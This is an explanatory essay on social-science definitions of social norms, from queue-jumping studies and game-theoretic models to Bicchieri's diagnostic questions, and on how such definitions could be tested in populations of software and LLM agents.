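# Social norms: how social science defines them, and how to tell whether a population of software agents has one

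## What a social norm is, and why the question arises for software agents

A social norm is a shared expectation about how the members of a group will behave and how they should behave. Most norms are unwritten, and people enforce them with approval and disapproval more often than with fines or courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls them "the informal rules that govern behavior in groups and societies". This is a fair starting point, but scholars who try to be more exact disagree on the definition. Nearly all of their work is about people. The question now arises in computing too, because software agents (programs that choose their own actions within some task) interact in large numbers and sometimes all end up doing the same thing. It is harder than it may seem to judge whether this shared behavior is a norm.

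### A queue and its parts

People arriving at a railway ticket window go to the back of the line. This is a behavioural regularity, a pattern of action that most members of a population show in a given kind of situation. Everyone in the line also predicts that the next person will do the same, and thinks that they ought to. If someone walks to the front instead, others may stare, make a remark, or put a hand on the person's shoulder. Social scientists call such a response a sanction, a term that covers rewards and praise as well as punishment and blame.

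In an experiment published in 1986, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his students tested how people react when someone jumps a queue. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, assistants went to 129 queues in New York, at betting shops, railway stations and elsewhere. The assistant stepped in between the third and fourth person, said in a neutral tone "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", faced forward, and left after a minute or as soon as anyone complained. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) reports that people took physical action in 10% of the lines, objected aloud in 21%, and used only looks and gestures in another 15%. In slightly more than half of the lines, nobody visibly reacted.

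So people enforce even a norm this familiar inconsistently. With a single intruder, the person directly behind objected 36.4% of the time, the next person back 14.3%, and the two after that never, though all of them lost one place. The person just ahead of the intruder, who lost nothing, objected 22.7% of the time. Self-interest alone doesn't explain this pattern. France Leclerc, who later studied queues with colleagues, offered an explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Reading Between the (Long) Lines* (1992). If you are right behind the intruder, she said, "You are the person expected to say something." There seems to be a second norm about who should defend the first. When Milgram's team placed two passive assistants behind the intruder, the first genuine customer further back never objected.

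People mind breaches even when they lose nothing by them. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, gave queue-jumping scenarios to fans waiting overnight for good floor spots at a concert, and the violations upset fans even when their own outcome stayed the same. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural architecture of social punishment*, asked participants to imagine standing in a line of six for cinema tickets and to rate, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to stop a queue-jumper. Each step the jumper took towards the front, which harmed one more person, raised the probability of the top rating by 12%. Each step the participant's own place moved towards the back, where waiting is more of a burden, raised it by 10%. The difference between the two effects is small. The participants also only had to imagine objecting, which is easier than doing it, and people in the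 real queues Milgram studied objected a good deal less.

People's behaviour can also differ from what they consider permissible. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce figures from interviews that Leon Mann carried out in 1967 among people queueing for tickets at a Melbourne stadium. Of those near the front, 39% belonged to a shift system, in which one person could hold up to four places, but only 25% considered place-keeping permissible. If both answers concern the same practice, some of these people were doing something they did not consider permissible, which an observer could not have learned just by watching the queue.

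### Two meanings of "expect"

The English word "expect" can express either a prediction or a demand. *Expressing Expectations* (Crespo, Karawani and Veltman 2018) contrasts the forecast "We expect sunshine all day" with a parent's demand, "I expect you to be back home at 11PM". The parent can say this without contradiction while being quite sure that the child will come in at midnight. People often slide between the two meanings, as when someone expects a car to start and gets angry at it when it doesn't. The paper's formal model uses the same kind of mathematical structure for both meanings, an ordering of possible situations, which ranks them from more to less normal for predictions and from better to worse for demands.

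Work on norms must also distinguish a demand from a belief about a demand. I may think that people ought to queue, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a personal normative belief. I may also believe that the others in the line think I ought to queue, whatever I think myself. The literature calls this second-order belief a normative expectation, though Crespo and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for the demand itself. It is paired with the empirical expectation, a belief about what others in the group do or will do. The encyclopedia argues that often only the second-order belief affects behaviour. A person who privately finds queueing silly may still queue to avoid the others' disapproval.

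Much of the disagreement about norms arises because some writers take "shared expectation" to mean a shared prediction and others take it to mean a demand. Those who mean a prediction will find norms almost everywhere, including in many patterns that nobody would defend, while those who mean a demand will find fewer. The difference is greater for software, because it is easy to write a program that predicts what other programs will do, but much less clear what would count as a program holding that they ought to do it.

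### Three kinds of artificial agent

The oldest kind of agent follows rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe such agents as working from explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, which a developer can read and check line by line. A population of these agents is a set of programs running in one simulation or system, often copies of each other with different starting values. They interact through channels the programmer provided, which pass one program's output to another as input. A developer who can read all the rules still may not foresee the result. A programmer who writes "go to the back of the line" has chosen the pattern that follows, but agents programmed to "do what most of your neighbours did last time" can settle into a pattern that nobody chose.

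Agents trained by reinforcement learning learn their behaviour by trial and error. An agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The result is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. A population may consist of separate learners, each with its own history of rewards, or of many copies of one finished policy. Agents interact when one agent's action changes the reward another receives. If both are still learning, each is adjusting to a partner whose behaviour keeps changing.

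An LLM agent uses a large language model to choose its actions. The model is a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers often refine it with reinforcement learning, so LLM agents overlap with agents that learn that way. Bădică and colleagues list what developers add around the model: a profile that sets the agent's role, a memory, some means of planning, and tools such as web search or code execution. The agents in a population often run on the same model and differ only in profile and memory. They interact mostly by exchanging messages in ordinary language, and each message becomes part of the text from which the receiving model produces its next action. Nobody can find a rule by looking inside the model, which Bădică and colleagues call "a big black box".

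### Payoffs and equilibrium

Much of the theory of norms borrows from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game lists the players, the options open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. An equilibrium is a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

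Two drivers meet on a road with no markings. Each cell of the table lists the payoff of the driver who chooses the row, then the payoff of the driver who chooses the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both drivers to keep left, or for both to keep right, because a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. This is a coordination game because the players want to match and more than one way of matching is stable. The payoffs in the table don't determine which side a country will end up on, so that depends on history. In a large population where a share *p* of the others keeps right, keeping right yields *p* on average and keeping left yields 1 − *p*. Right is the better choice whenever more than half of the others choose it. An even split is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching, but the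 slightest imbalance tips the population to one side.

The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. Each of two players can cooperate or defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated.

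Repeating the game can change that. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *d* that the same two players meet again, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Cooperating throughout earns an average total of 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well when *d* is one half or more.

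According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers define norms as equilibria of coordination games, or as cooperative equilibria in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, sustained by self-fulfilling expectations. Some theorists add that a norm changes the payoffs. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) uses equilibrium to explain queueing norms. It models customers who care only about their own waiting costs and who decide both whether to cut in and whether to let others cut in. If they meet only once, first come, first served is the only order of service that can hold in equilibrium, and the customers must turn intruders away. If they keep coming back and are patient enough, a rule that lets urgent or quick requests go first can hold.

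They might like that rule because it shortens waits. Suppose a customer with a ten-minute request stands ahead of one with a one-minute request. In order of arrival, the second customer waits ten minutes, but if they swap, the first waits only one. Everyone is sometimes the one in a hurry, so over many visits everyone benefits, and the threat of returning to strict order keeps people from inventing emergencies. Allon and Hanany mention a paediatrician in Haifa whose door carried a sign asking patients to let more urgent cases through.

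*The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) points out that theories of informal order usually rely on close-knit groups whose members can punish one another later, but queues form among strangers who will probably never meet again. It attributes order in queues to a human tendency to reciprocate, rather than to self-interest. This tendency leads people to respect the line and punish those who don't. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. The one-off version of Allon and Hanany's model requires customers to reject intruders, and in more than half of Milgram's lines nobody did. The angry U2 fans look like reciprocators, but Allon and Hanany can also account for them with a version of the model in which customers punish any breach they see, whether or not it hurt them. The dispute matters for artificial agents because quite simple programs could have a norm if payoffs and repeated meetings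 are enough to sustain one, but probably couldn't if it takes something like indignation.

### Why the cause of a pattern matters

Suppose a company runs a hundred LLM agents that sort customer complaints and pass them to each other. All hundred label a certain kind of complaint "urgent", and the company wants this to stop.

The agents may agree on a label because they all run on the same model, and that model tends to produce it. Each agent would then use the label even if it had never exchanged a message with the others, and changing the model would change the behaviour in all of them at once.

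Or perhaps the agents agree because of one another. Early on, some agents happened to use the label, others picked it up from their messages, and now an agent that uses a different one causes confusion downstream. If each agent's payoff is the share of the others that use the same label, as in the driving game, then reprogramming one agent lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Each of the others still matches 98 of the other 99, so none of them has a reason to switch. The company would have to switch about half of the agents before the rest gained by following. Installing a new model might not help either, if it also follows what other agents do and the old messages are still in memory.

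Bădică and colleagues explain that a fact or instruction placed in a language model's prompt affects its output only in that session. To change the model itself, developers have to fine-tune it, that is, train it further, which is expensive. A pattern shared by a population of agents can therefore lie in the model they all use or in the text they exchange, and a remedy aimed at one can leave the other unchanged. The two can also combine, when a slight bias in the model grows into unanimity through conversation.

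A newcomer built on another company's model will tend to adopt a pattern that the group sustains, provided it responds to the others at all, but it has no particular reason to share a quirk of a model it doesn't run on. Anyone who has to predict what a mixed population will do next year therefore needs to know whether a pattern is sustained by the group or comes from a model that some of the agents share.

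On some accounts, a norm requires more than mutual influence, since agents might copy one another without any of them believing that they ought to follow the pattern. Deciding whether a population has a norm therefore starts with choosing a definition. The next steps are to ask whether the pattern might instead be a habit, a custom, a convention, a moral rule, a law or an instruction written by a programmer, and what agents must be capable of before the word "norm" applies to them. The tests then examine whether the agents share the pattern, what expectations lie behind it, whether their rewards and punishments maintain it, and whether a different pattern could have arisen. Studying a public network of agents, where nobody controls the conditions, involves all of these steps together, and only after that is it possible to say what a claim that software agents have a norm requires.

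## Choosing a definition of a norm

Scholars have defined norms in many different ways. *Mapping the Social-Norms Literature* (2020), which compares earlier reviews of the field, describes the theory as "multifaceted and at times contradictory". A group can have a norm under one definition but not under another, even when everyone agrees about what its members do and think. The choice of definition therefore determines what would count as evidence that software agents have a norm.

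### Gibbs's typology

In 1956 the sociologist Richard Morris listed seventeen characteristics in which norms differ, such as how many people know about a norm, how severely they punish violations and how early in life they learn it. According to Verhagen's *Normtypologies* (2007), Jack Gibbs took up this list in 1965 and tried to separate the characteristics that define a norm from those that vary from one norm to another. His scheme has three dimensions. Collective evaluation is agreement within a group about what people ought to do, and collective expectation is agreement about what they will do. Reaction covers how likely it is that someone will try to sanction an act, who may do so, and whether they may use force.

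A group may or may not have a collective evaluation of an act, and may or may not have a collective expectation about it, which makes four combinations. Each can occur with any of five kinds of reaction. Either a sanction is unlikely, or it is likely and takes one of four forms, depending on whether anyone may apply it or only people of a certain status, and on whether they may use force. That gives twenty types, but the one with no collective evaluation, no collective expectation and little chance of a sanction isn't normative, so nineteen remain.

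| | Sanction unlikely | Anyone may sanction, without force | Anyone may sanction, perhaps with force | Only some may sanction, without force | Only some may sanction, perhaps with force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation and expectation** | Collective conventions | Collective morals | Collective mores | Collective rules | Collective laws |
| **Evaluation only** | Problematic conventions | Problematic morals | Problematic mores | Problematic rules | Problematic laws |
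| **Expectation only** | Customs | Possibly empty | Possibly empty | Exogenous rules | Exogenous laws |
| **Neither** | Not normative | Possibly empty | Possibly empty | Coercive rules | Coercive laws |

The labels are Gibbs's own, and other writers use words like "custom" and "convention" differently. Four of the nineteen types may have no real examples. In all four, any member of the group is likely to punish the act even though the group has no shared view of whether it is wrong. Ordinary people seem to have little reason to do this, though officials might have one. For example, an occupying army can enforce a curfew that the inhabitants neither approve of nor expect one another to keep, which would be a coercive law in Gibbs's terms.

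When Williams and Gibbs wrote *Norms*, a pair of encyclopedia articles, most definitions of a norm required agreement about what people ought to do. Gibbs objects that such definitions exclude unpopular laws. He adds that a group may expect its members to drink alcohol without having a definite view on whether they should.

The weak point of the scheme is the phrase "high probability". Gibbs admits that any cut-off, including 50%, is arbitrary. In Milgram's study of queues, somebody reacted to the intruder, if only with a look, in 46% of the lines. The rule against pushing in would therefore be a collective convention with a cut-off at 50%, but would move into the columns for morals or mores with a cut-off at 40%. If looks and gestures don't count as sanctions, the figure drops to 31%.

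Counting opinions also misses how strongly people hold them. Gibbs thought the overwhelming majority of Americans in his day would say that a bride ought to take her husband's surname and that a man ought not to have sex with his mother. A survey that only counted answers would make the two norms look equally strong.

### Definitions that require an "ought"

Nineteen types are a lot to test for, but Hechter and Opp's *Introduction* to a volume of studies on how norms arise divides definitions into just two kinds. On an "oughtness" definition, a norm is behaviour that people believe they ought to perform whatever the consequences for themselves. For example, a man who fought a duel was prepared to die for his honour. On a "regularity" definition, a norm is a regularity in behaviour that creates expectations but no moral obligation, and an observer can recognise it because people who deviate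 are punished. For example, the police expect a person they stop to behave respectfully, and may use force if the person runs or reaches for something that looks like a weapon. Hechter and Opp think that oughtness norms control behaviour better, because people who have absorbed such a norm are likely to feel guilt or shame at breaking it even if nobody finds out.

The sociologist Talcott Parsons gave an oughtness definition in 1937. He wrote that a norm is "a verbal description of a concrete course of action" that people regard as desirable, combined with an injunction to make future actions conform to it. He wanted to explain why people who each pursue their own satisfaction don't end up in permanent conflict. He argued that they share values, which their parents and others instil from infancy until the values become part of the personality, a process sociologists call internalisation. People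 who have internalised a norm want to do what it prescribes, so they comply without supervision.

If Parsons was right, norms should change slowly, people's beliefs about what they ought to do should match what they do, and their expectations of others should not affect their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence against all three predictions. Norms can change quickly, and new ones often form in a short time among strangers. Beliefs about honesty, which people typically acquire in childhood, are often uncorrelated with honest behaviour. Warner and DeFleur found in 1969 that whether people discriminated depended mainly on what they believed society wanted them to do, rather than what they themselves thought right. The encyclopedia concludes that Parsons may have described a particular kind of moral norm, but not social norms in general.

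Horne and Mollborn (2020), in *Norms*, keep the "ought" but locate it in the group, defining norms as group-level evaluations of behaviour. Sociologists had for a time been sceptical of norms because they thought the concept left too little room for conflict, inequality and people's own choices. A group-level definition avoids part of that problem, since a group can disapprove of an act even if some members have never absorbed the disapproval and some resist it. Horne (2001) had found that many definitions share three components: a rule, external sanctions, and enough consensus that members recognise the norm and feel entitled to enforce it. How to derive the group's evaluation from individuals remains unclear. It might be the sum of their private opinions, or whatever they publicly treat as the group's view.

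Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013) are more exact. On their account, a principle P is a norm in a group G if and only if two conditions hold:

1. A significant proportion of G's members have normative attitudes that correspond to P.
2. A significant proportion of G's members know that a significant proportion have such attitudes.

A normative attitude here is a person's own judgement, feeling or demand in support of P. Brennan and his co-authors define norms in terms of these attitudes because they think norms make people accountable to one another, in a position to praise and blame, which a mere shared practice doesn't do. This is also why they require people to know that others share their attitudes. If everyone in a village privately disapproved of littering but thought they were alone, nobody who complained could count on support.

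### Definitions that look at conduct and sanctions

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who studied norms by simulating simple players, defined a norm without referring to beliefs. By his definition, a norm exists where people usually act in a certain way and others often punish those who don't. Its main attraction is that an observer can apply it from outside. Because "usually" and "often" are matters of degree, it also allows a norm to grow or fade gradually. Axelrod knew that others defined norms by expectations or values. Gallagher and Docherty (2022), in *What role[s] do expectations play in norm dynamics?*, quote his remark that expectations, values and behaviour "are often closely linked".

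The sociologist James Coleman, in a 1990 book, also tied norms to sanctions, but he added the idea of a right. A norm about an act exists when people other than the one performing it hold the socially recognised right to control it. If diners at a shared table may tell a smoker to stop, and the smoker accepts that they may, there is a norm about smoking at the table. If the decision is the smoker's alone, there is no such norm, even if the smoke bothers the others. Coleman's reason comes from economics. Some activities help or harm bystanders without any compensation, and bystanders who are harmed have an interest in gaining control over those activities. They exercise that control through sanctions. Coleman fits the regularity camp less neatly than Axelrod does, because a recognised right already looks much like an "ought".

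Critics have raised several objections to this family of definitions. Gibbs warned that anyone who infers a norm from people's conformity, and then explains their conformity by the norm, argues in a circle. Evidence of punishment helps to break the circle, but punishment can be hard to recognise. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only way to punish a player who defected is to defect in turn, so a record of two defections doesn't show whether the later one was a punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anthropologists have described norms without sanctions. It also points to rules that people obey only because of the penalty, such as a ban on naked sunbathing. Someone who keeps a swimsuit on to avoid a fine has a decisive reason to do so whatever the other bathers do.

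Who does the punishing is also a puzzle. Everyone benefits when somebody confronts a queue-jumper, but the person who does it takes on the trouble and risk. Axelrod proposed that a further norm, a metanorm, requires people to punish rule-breakers. But somebody then has to enforce the metanorm, which raises the same problem.

### Bicchieri's conditional preference

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri combines elements of both views. According to the definition in her 2006 book, people who comply with a social norm have a conditional preference, which means that they prefer to follow the rule only if they hold certain expectations. The empirical expectation is that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group follows the rule in situations of this kind. The normative expectation is that a sufficiently large part of the group expects them to follow it. In one version, they also believe that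 the others would prefer them to conform and may sanction them if they don't. They don't have to think the rule is a good one, only to believe that others think they ought to follow it.

This explains why people can conform to a rule that goes against their interests and still abandon it quickly. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that when interests align, as with driving on the same side of the road, the empirical expectation may be enough for people to conform. When a rule goes against their interests, knowing that others follow it can make cheating more tempting, so conformity also requires normative expectations.

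Bicchieri argues that a norm transforms the situation people are in. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, the payoffs ran from 5 (best) through 3 and 1 to 0 (worst), and defecting against a cooperator earned the 5. For people who know of a norm of cooperation and hold the right expectations, she ranks the outcomes differently:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
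| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

Cheating a cooperator is now only third best, because the player would rather conform when others do. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. Suppose a player expects a share *q* of the others to cooperate. Cooperating then earns 5*q* on average and defecting earns *q* + 3(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%. Bicchieri gives only the ranking, and other numbers with the same ranking could give a different threshold.

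She leaves the meaning of "sufficiently large" to each person, since people differ in how many others must conform before they will, and they rarely know exactly how many do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an honest community that a large group of thieves enters, after which the original members stop expecting honesty and stop being honest themselves. This can happen abruptly. Suppose that in a town of 100 honest people, 60 stay honest as long as at least half of the population is honest, and the other 40 require at least 80%. If 20 thieves move in, the honest share is 83% and nobody changes. If 30 move in, the share is 77%, so the 40 stop being honest. The share then falls to 46%, and the other 60 stop too.

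Personal thresholds are realistic but awkward to measure. *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh*, a field study of norms about women, reads the definition as requiring a belief that "a majority" conform and that "most people" think one ought to. This is practical, but it brings back the uniform cut-off that Gibbs considered arbitrary. Brennan and his co-authors have the same difficulty with "a significant proportion".

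### Four hard cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses toothbrushing as an example of a common habit that isn't a norm, while Bell and Cox (2015), in *Social Norms: Do We Love Norms Too Much?*, use "People should brush their teeth" as an example of a norm. Each is right under some definition. Most adults probably think that people ought to brush, and know that others think so, which is all Brennan and his co-authors require. Toothbrushing probably also meets Horne and Mollborn's definition, and Parsons's if people feel guilty when they skip an evening. It probably doesn't meet Axelrod's, because people brush in private, so others can rarely punish them for not brushing.

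Toothbrushing is not a social norm on Bicchieri's definition, since a person who learned that the neighbours had all stopped would most likely carry on. In the encyclopedia's contrasting example, someone who expects an employer to pay by seniority won't ask for a salary that reflects their education. The difference affects how the behaviour can be changed. Convincing people one at a time that a change would be good for their teeth is enough to change how they brush, but a person convinced that education deserves more pay may still not ask for it if they expect the employer to pay by seniority.

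A norm can also exist when hardly anyone is seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving at the time, tried hard to avoid situations that called for sharing. They hunted alone so that nobody would be there to claim part of the meat, and they avoided accepting gifts. An observer would have seen few acts of sharing and few open refusals for anyone to punish, so by Axelrod's definition there was no norm of sharing. But people have reason to dodge an obligation only if they think others would hold them to it, so there can still be a norm of sharing under definitions based on attitudes or expectations.

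Bicchieri's definition fits the Ik, though not easily. On her account, a norm can exist while nobody follows it, provided that enough people would follow it if they had the right expectations. Yet the community overrun by thieves is supposed to lose its norm of honesty once people stop expecting honesty. The Ik may have been partway to losing a norm of sharing, since a hunter still expected others to demand a share but perhaps no longer expected them to share with him. Alternatively, a hungry man may hide food simply because other hungry people will take it. Solitary hunting is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, it would help to know whether a hunter caught with meat handed some over, and whether the others felt wronged if he refused.

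People often comply when there is almost no chance that anyone will catch them. This fits Parsons's view, in which people follow internalised norms even when nobody is watching. It is also consistent with Axelrod's definition, because a population can usually conform and often punish the deviants it sees, even if many members would conform anyway. But it is evidence against the idea that people conform only from fear of punishment. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, offers another explanation, which is that people learn norms through repeated interactions and then apply them by default, without much thought, until the disadvantage of complying becomes obvious. She accepts that people internalise some rules more deeply, such as the rule against gratuitous harm, but classifies those as moral norms.

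An experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that people are less likely to follow a norm when others can't tell whether they have. They used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The proposer could offer an equal split of $5 each, keep $8 and give $2, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants believed that most others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers used the coin most often when responders would know about it. When responders knew that the coin was available but couldn't tell whether an $8–$2 split came from the coin or from the proposer, $8–$2 became the most common choice. When responders didn't know that the coin existed, proposers chose the equal split considerably more often than the coin. Many proposers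 apparently cared about looking fair by whatever standard the responder could apply. A definition that required people to comply unseen would exclude much of what we normally call norms.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group misjudge what the others do or approve of. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. In the mid-1980s, Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz found that students at a small American college overestimated how much their fellow students drank. *A Critical Appraisal of the Social Norms Approach as an Interventional Strategy* (Dempsey, McAlaney and Bewick, 2018) reports that people misperceive both what their peers do and what their peers approve of, and that those with larger misperceptions are more likely to drink heavily. This is a correlation, and it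 may arise because heavy drinkers assume that others are like them.

The definitions give different answers for a hypothetical office of twenty people. Each person thinks it pointless to stay after six but believes the other nineteen think everyone should, so all twenty stay. Parsons would find no norm, since nobody has internalised the value. Brennan and his co-authors would find none either, because the workers lack the required attitudes and their false beliefs about each other's attitudes don't count as knowledge. Bicchieri would find a norm, because false expectations can sustain a conditional preference just as well as true ones. Axelrod would too if the workers also frowned at anyone who left early, perhaps to look committed. For Horne and Mollborn, the answer depends on whether the group's evaluation consists of members' private opinions or the view they publicly act on.

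Bicchieri's answer seems the most useful here because the pattern is stable, everyone feels bound by it, and it might collapse if the twenty told one another what they really thought. Bell and Cox measure approval and perceived approval separately, so they don't have to give a single verdict. In this office they would record almost no approval and a lot of perceived approval, which is more informative than either "norm" or "no norm".

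### Whether expectations are part of a norm or its effect

One objection to defining norms by shared expectations is that the norm seems to come before the expectations. People who are asked why they expect others to queue will probably say that there is a rule about it. If the rule does come first, the expectations are an effect of the norm, not part of it. If the norm were just the expectation, saying that people expect queueing because there is a norm would explain nothing.

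The problem is easy to see in the study of international relations. In *The Politics of International Norms*, Stimmer quotes two common definitions of norms, as standards of appropriate behaviour and as "collective expectations". A standard could exist before anyone expected others to meet it, so the objection threatens only the second definition. Gallagher and Docherty quote a 1996 passage in which Jepperson and colleagues treat norms both as expectations and as a source of them, first calling norms "collective expectations about proper behavior for a given identity" and a little later claiming that they "establish expectations" about how actors will behave.

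Gallagher and Docherty think both statements are true, since norms embody some expectations and generate others. They cite Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide". There was not yet a norm of treating genocide as a crime when he demanded that the world recognise it as one. His demand helped to create the norm, so it can't have been an effect of it. The circularity disappears if we keep track of whose expectations we mean and when they held them. A newcomer to a queue expects order because the people already there expect it and act accordingly. Her expectation is an effect of theirs and becomes part of what the next arrival encounters.

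Bicchieri makes a stronger case with a thought experiment. If all life on Earth except you disappeared, a broken chair would still be a chair, whether or not you thought of it again. But the norm of telling the truth would be gone, because nobody would be left to tell the truth to or to believe that you should. If expectations were just an effect of norms, a norm should be able to outlast them, at least for a while.

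The objection still has some force when a rule exists outside anyone's head, as with a statute or a line in a program's instructions. If a norm is a standard, an instruction that every agent receives could be a norm even if no agent had any expectations about the others, but on Bicchieri's definition it couldn't. An experimenter could test how much the expectations affect the agents' behaviour by leaving the instruction in place, changing what the agents learn about one another, and measuring how much their behaviour changes.

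### What each definition requires of software agents

Axelrod's definition is the easiest to apply to software, since a log of who did what to whom may be enough, and computer scientists have often used something similar. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes norms as informal rules with social enforcement. Researchers who study animals have also proposed behavioural definitions, and the one in *Human and nonhuman norms* requires only patterns of conformity that a community socially maintains. These definitions let an investigation start without settling what a program believes, but they can't distinguish agents that share a norm from agents that each independently avoid a penalty.

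Bicchieri's definition requires much more evidence, including evidence of what agents believe other agents think. But it distinguishes toothbrushing from rules that people follow because of others, and it covers norms that nobody currently follows and norms that nobody privately supports. It is therefore the best working definition. Under it, a social norm is a rule that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to think it should be followed. A population that meets only Axelrod's conditions is still worth studying, as long as nobody reports that it has a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

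| Definition | Evidence needed from a population of agents | Evidence against a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | Agreement about what agents ought to do or will do, or a high rate of sanctions. The combination determines the type | No such agreement, and sanctions are rare |
| Parsons | Agents treat the pattern as desirable in itself and keep to it unobserved, whatever the others do | Agents drop the pattern when nobody can punish them |
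| Horne and Mollborn | Agents evaluate the act in similar ways, and treat the evaluation as the group's | Evaluations vary from agent to agent without any common view |
| Brennan and co-authors | Many agents hold the attitude themselves, and many know that many others do | Agents only believe, wrongly, that others hold the attitude |
| Axelrod | Agents usually act in the same way, and others often punish those they see deviating | Deviation brings no cost from other agents |
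| Coleman | Agents sanction the act, and the one that performs it treats their control over it as legitimate | Each agent alone decides whether to perform the act |
| Bicchieri | Agents expect enough others to conform and to think they should, and behaviour changes when these expectations change | Agents behave the same way whatever they learn about the others |

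## Separating norms from habits, customs, conventions and moral rules

Under Bicchieri's definition, a shared pattern of behaviour is a social norm only if people follow it because of what they expect from one another. Toothbrushing and wearing a coat in winter don't meet this condition. Nearly everyone in Pittsburgh wears a coat in January and expects others to, but people wear coats to keep warm. When Bicchieri taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, many computing students walked through the snow in shorts and flip-flops, and the people who saw them kept wearing their coats.

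### The diagnostic questions

Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* (2016) contains a decision tree for sorting such patterns. It comes down to three questions:

1. Would members act this way whatever the others did? If so, the pattern is a custom or a shared moral rule, or just a habit if only one person has it.
2. If not, is it enough for them to believe that others do it? If so, the pattern is a descriptive norm, and it may be a convention, which is one kind of descriptive norm.
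3. Or must they also believe that others think they should do it? If so, it is a social norm.

Psychologists often use "descriptive norm" for anything that people commonly do, including wearing coats. Bicchieri uses the term more narrowly and admits that this is unconventional. Max Weber used "convention" for something closer to a social norm.

The questions concern what people would do, so nobody needs to have thought about them beforehand. Someone may tell the truth all day without considering why. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book, Bicchieri suggests asking such a person whether they would still tell the truth in a world where people systematically lied. If they answer that this would be stupid, their honesty depends on other people's. To "prefer" something here means only to choose it, all things considered, so a person who loves chocolate but is allergic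 to it prefers vanilla. We can therefore ask what a program would choose without first settling whether it likes anything.

People may do what others do for different reasons. A girl who copies an actress's shoes is imitating her, and the actress doesn't know or care. Fund managers also imitate one another, because a loss looks less bad when everyone else made it. Drivers are coordinating, which requires mutual expectations. Each keeps right because they expect the others to. Only coordination produces a convention. The difference matters when someone wants to change the pattern. Montaigne noticed, for example, that French laws reserving velvet and gold lace for princes only made other people want them more.

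A pattern is a social norm only if the "should" behind it is more than advice. Friends may tell a man out of concern that he ought to lose weight, but they won't punish him for taking a second helping.

### Early marriage in two communities

Bicchieri imagines two groups whose members marry off their daughters as soon as they reach puberty. Parents in both groups believe that a young bride is more fertile and more likely to obey her in-laws, and that early marriage protects a girl from sexual violence and her family from the dishonour of a birth outside marriage. Parents in both groups are also under intense pressure. The only difference is that members of one group also believe their religion commands early marriage.

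A researcher could ask parents in the religious group what they would do if every other family waited until eighteen. Parents who take the command seriously will say it still binds them, so the practice is a moral rule, in the broad sense of a conviction that doesn't depend on other people. Parents in the other group might well wait too. The researcher could then ask them whether seeing other families wait would be enough to persuade them. If they would still hesitate because they believed the neighbours would think them bad parents, the practice is a social norm. Bicchieri implies these labels more than she states them, and real parents might answer differently.

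The diagnosis affects which interventions are likely to work. Safe schools for girls, payments to parents for attendance and jobs afterwards may change what people in both groups believe about the advantages of marrying young. Bicchieri expects the religious conviction to be much harder to change. In the other group, a family that changes its mind still faces its neighbours' disapproval, so families need to change together. In a hypothetical third community, dowries rise with the bride's age and parents marry their daughters early to save money. If they would do this whatever anyone else did or thought, early marriage is a custom there, and a subsidy might end it.

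The example isn't a pure case, because members of the religious group also believe that disobedience will disgrace the whole family, and disgrace depends on other people. Some parents may follow the rule to obey God and others to avoid disgrace, and many probably couldn't say which. Bicchieri accepts this kind of mixture, and says that the rule of female genital cutting can be unconditional for some members of a group and conditional for others. The label therefore applies first to each person's reasons, and to a community only if enough of its members share them.

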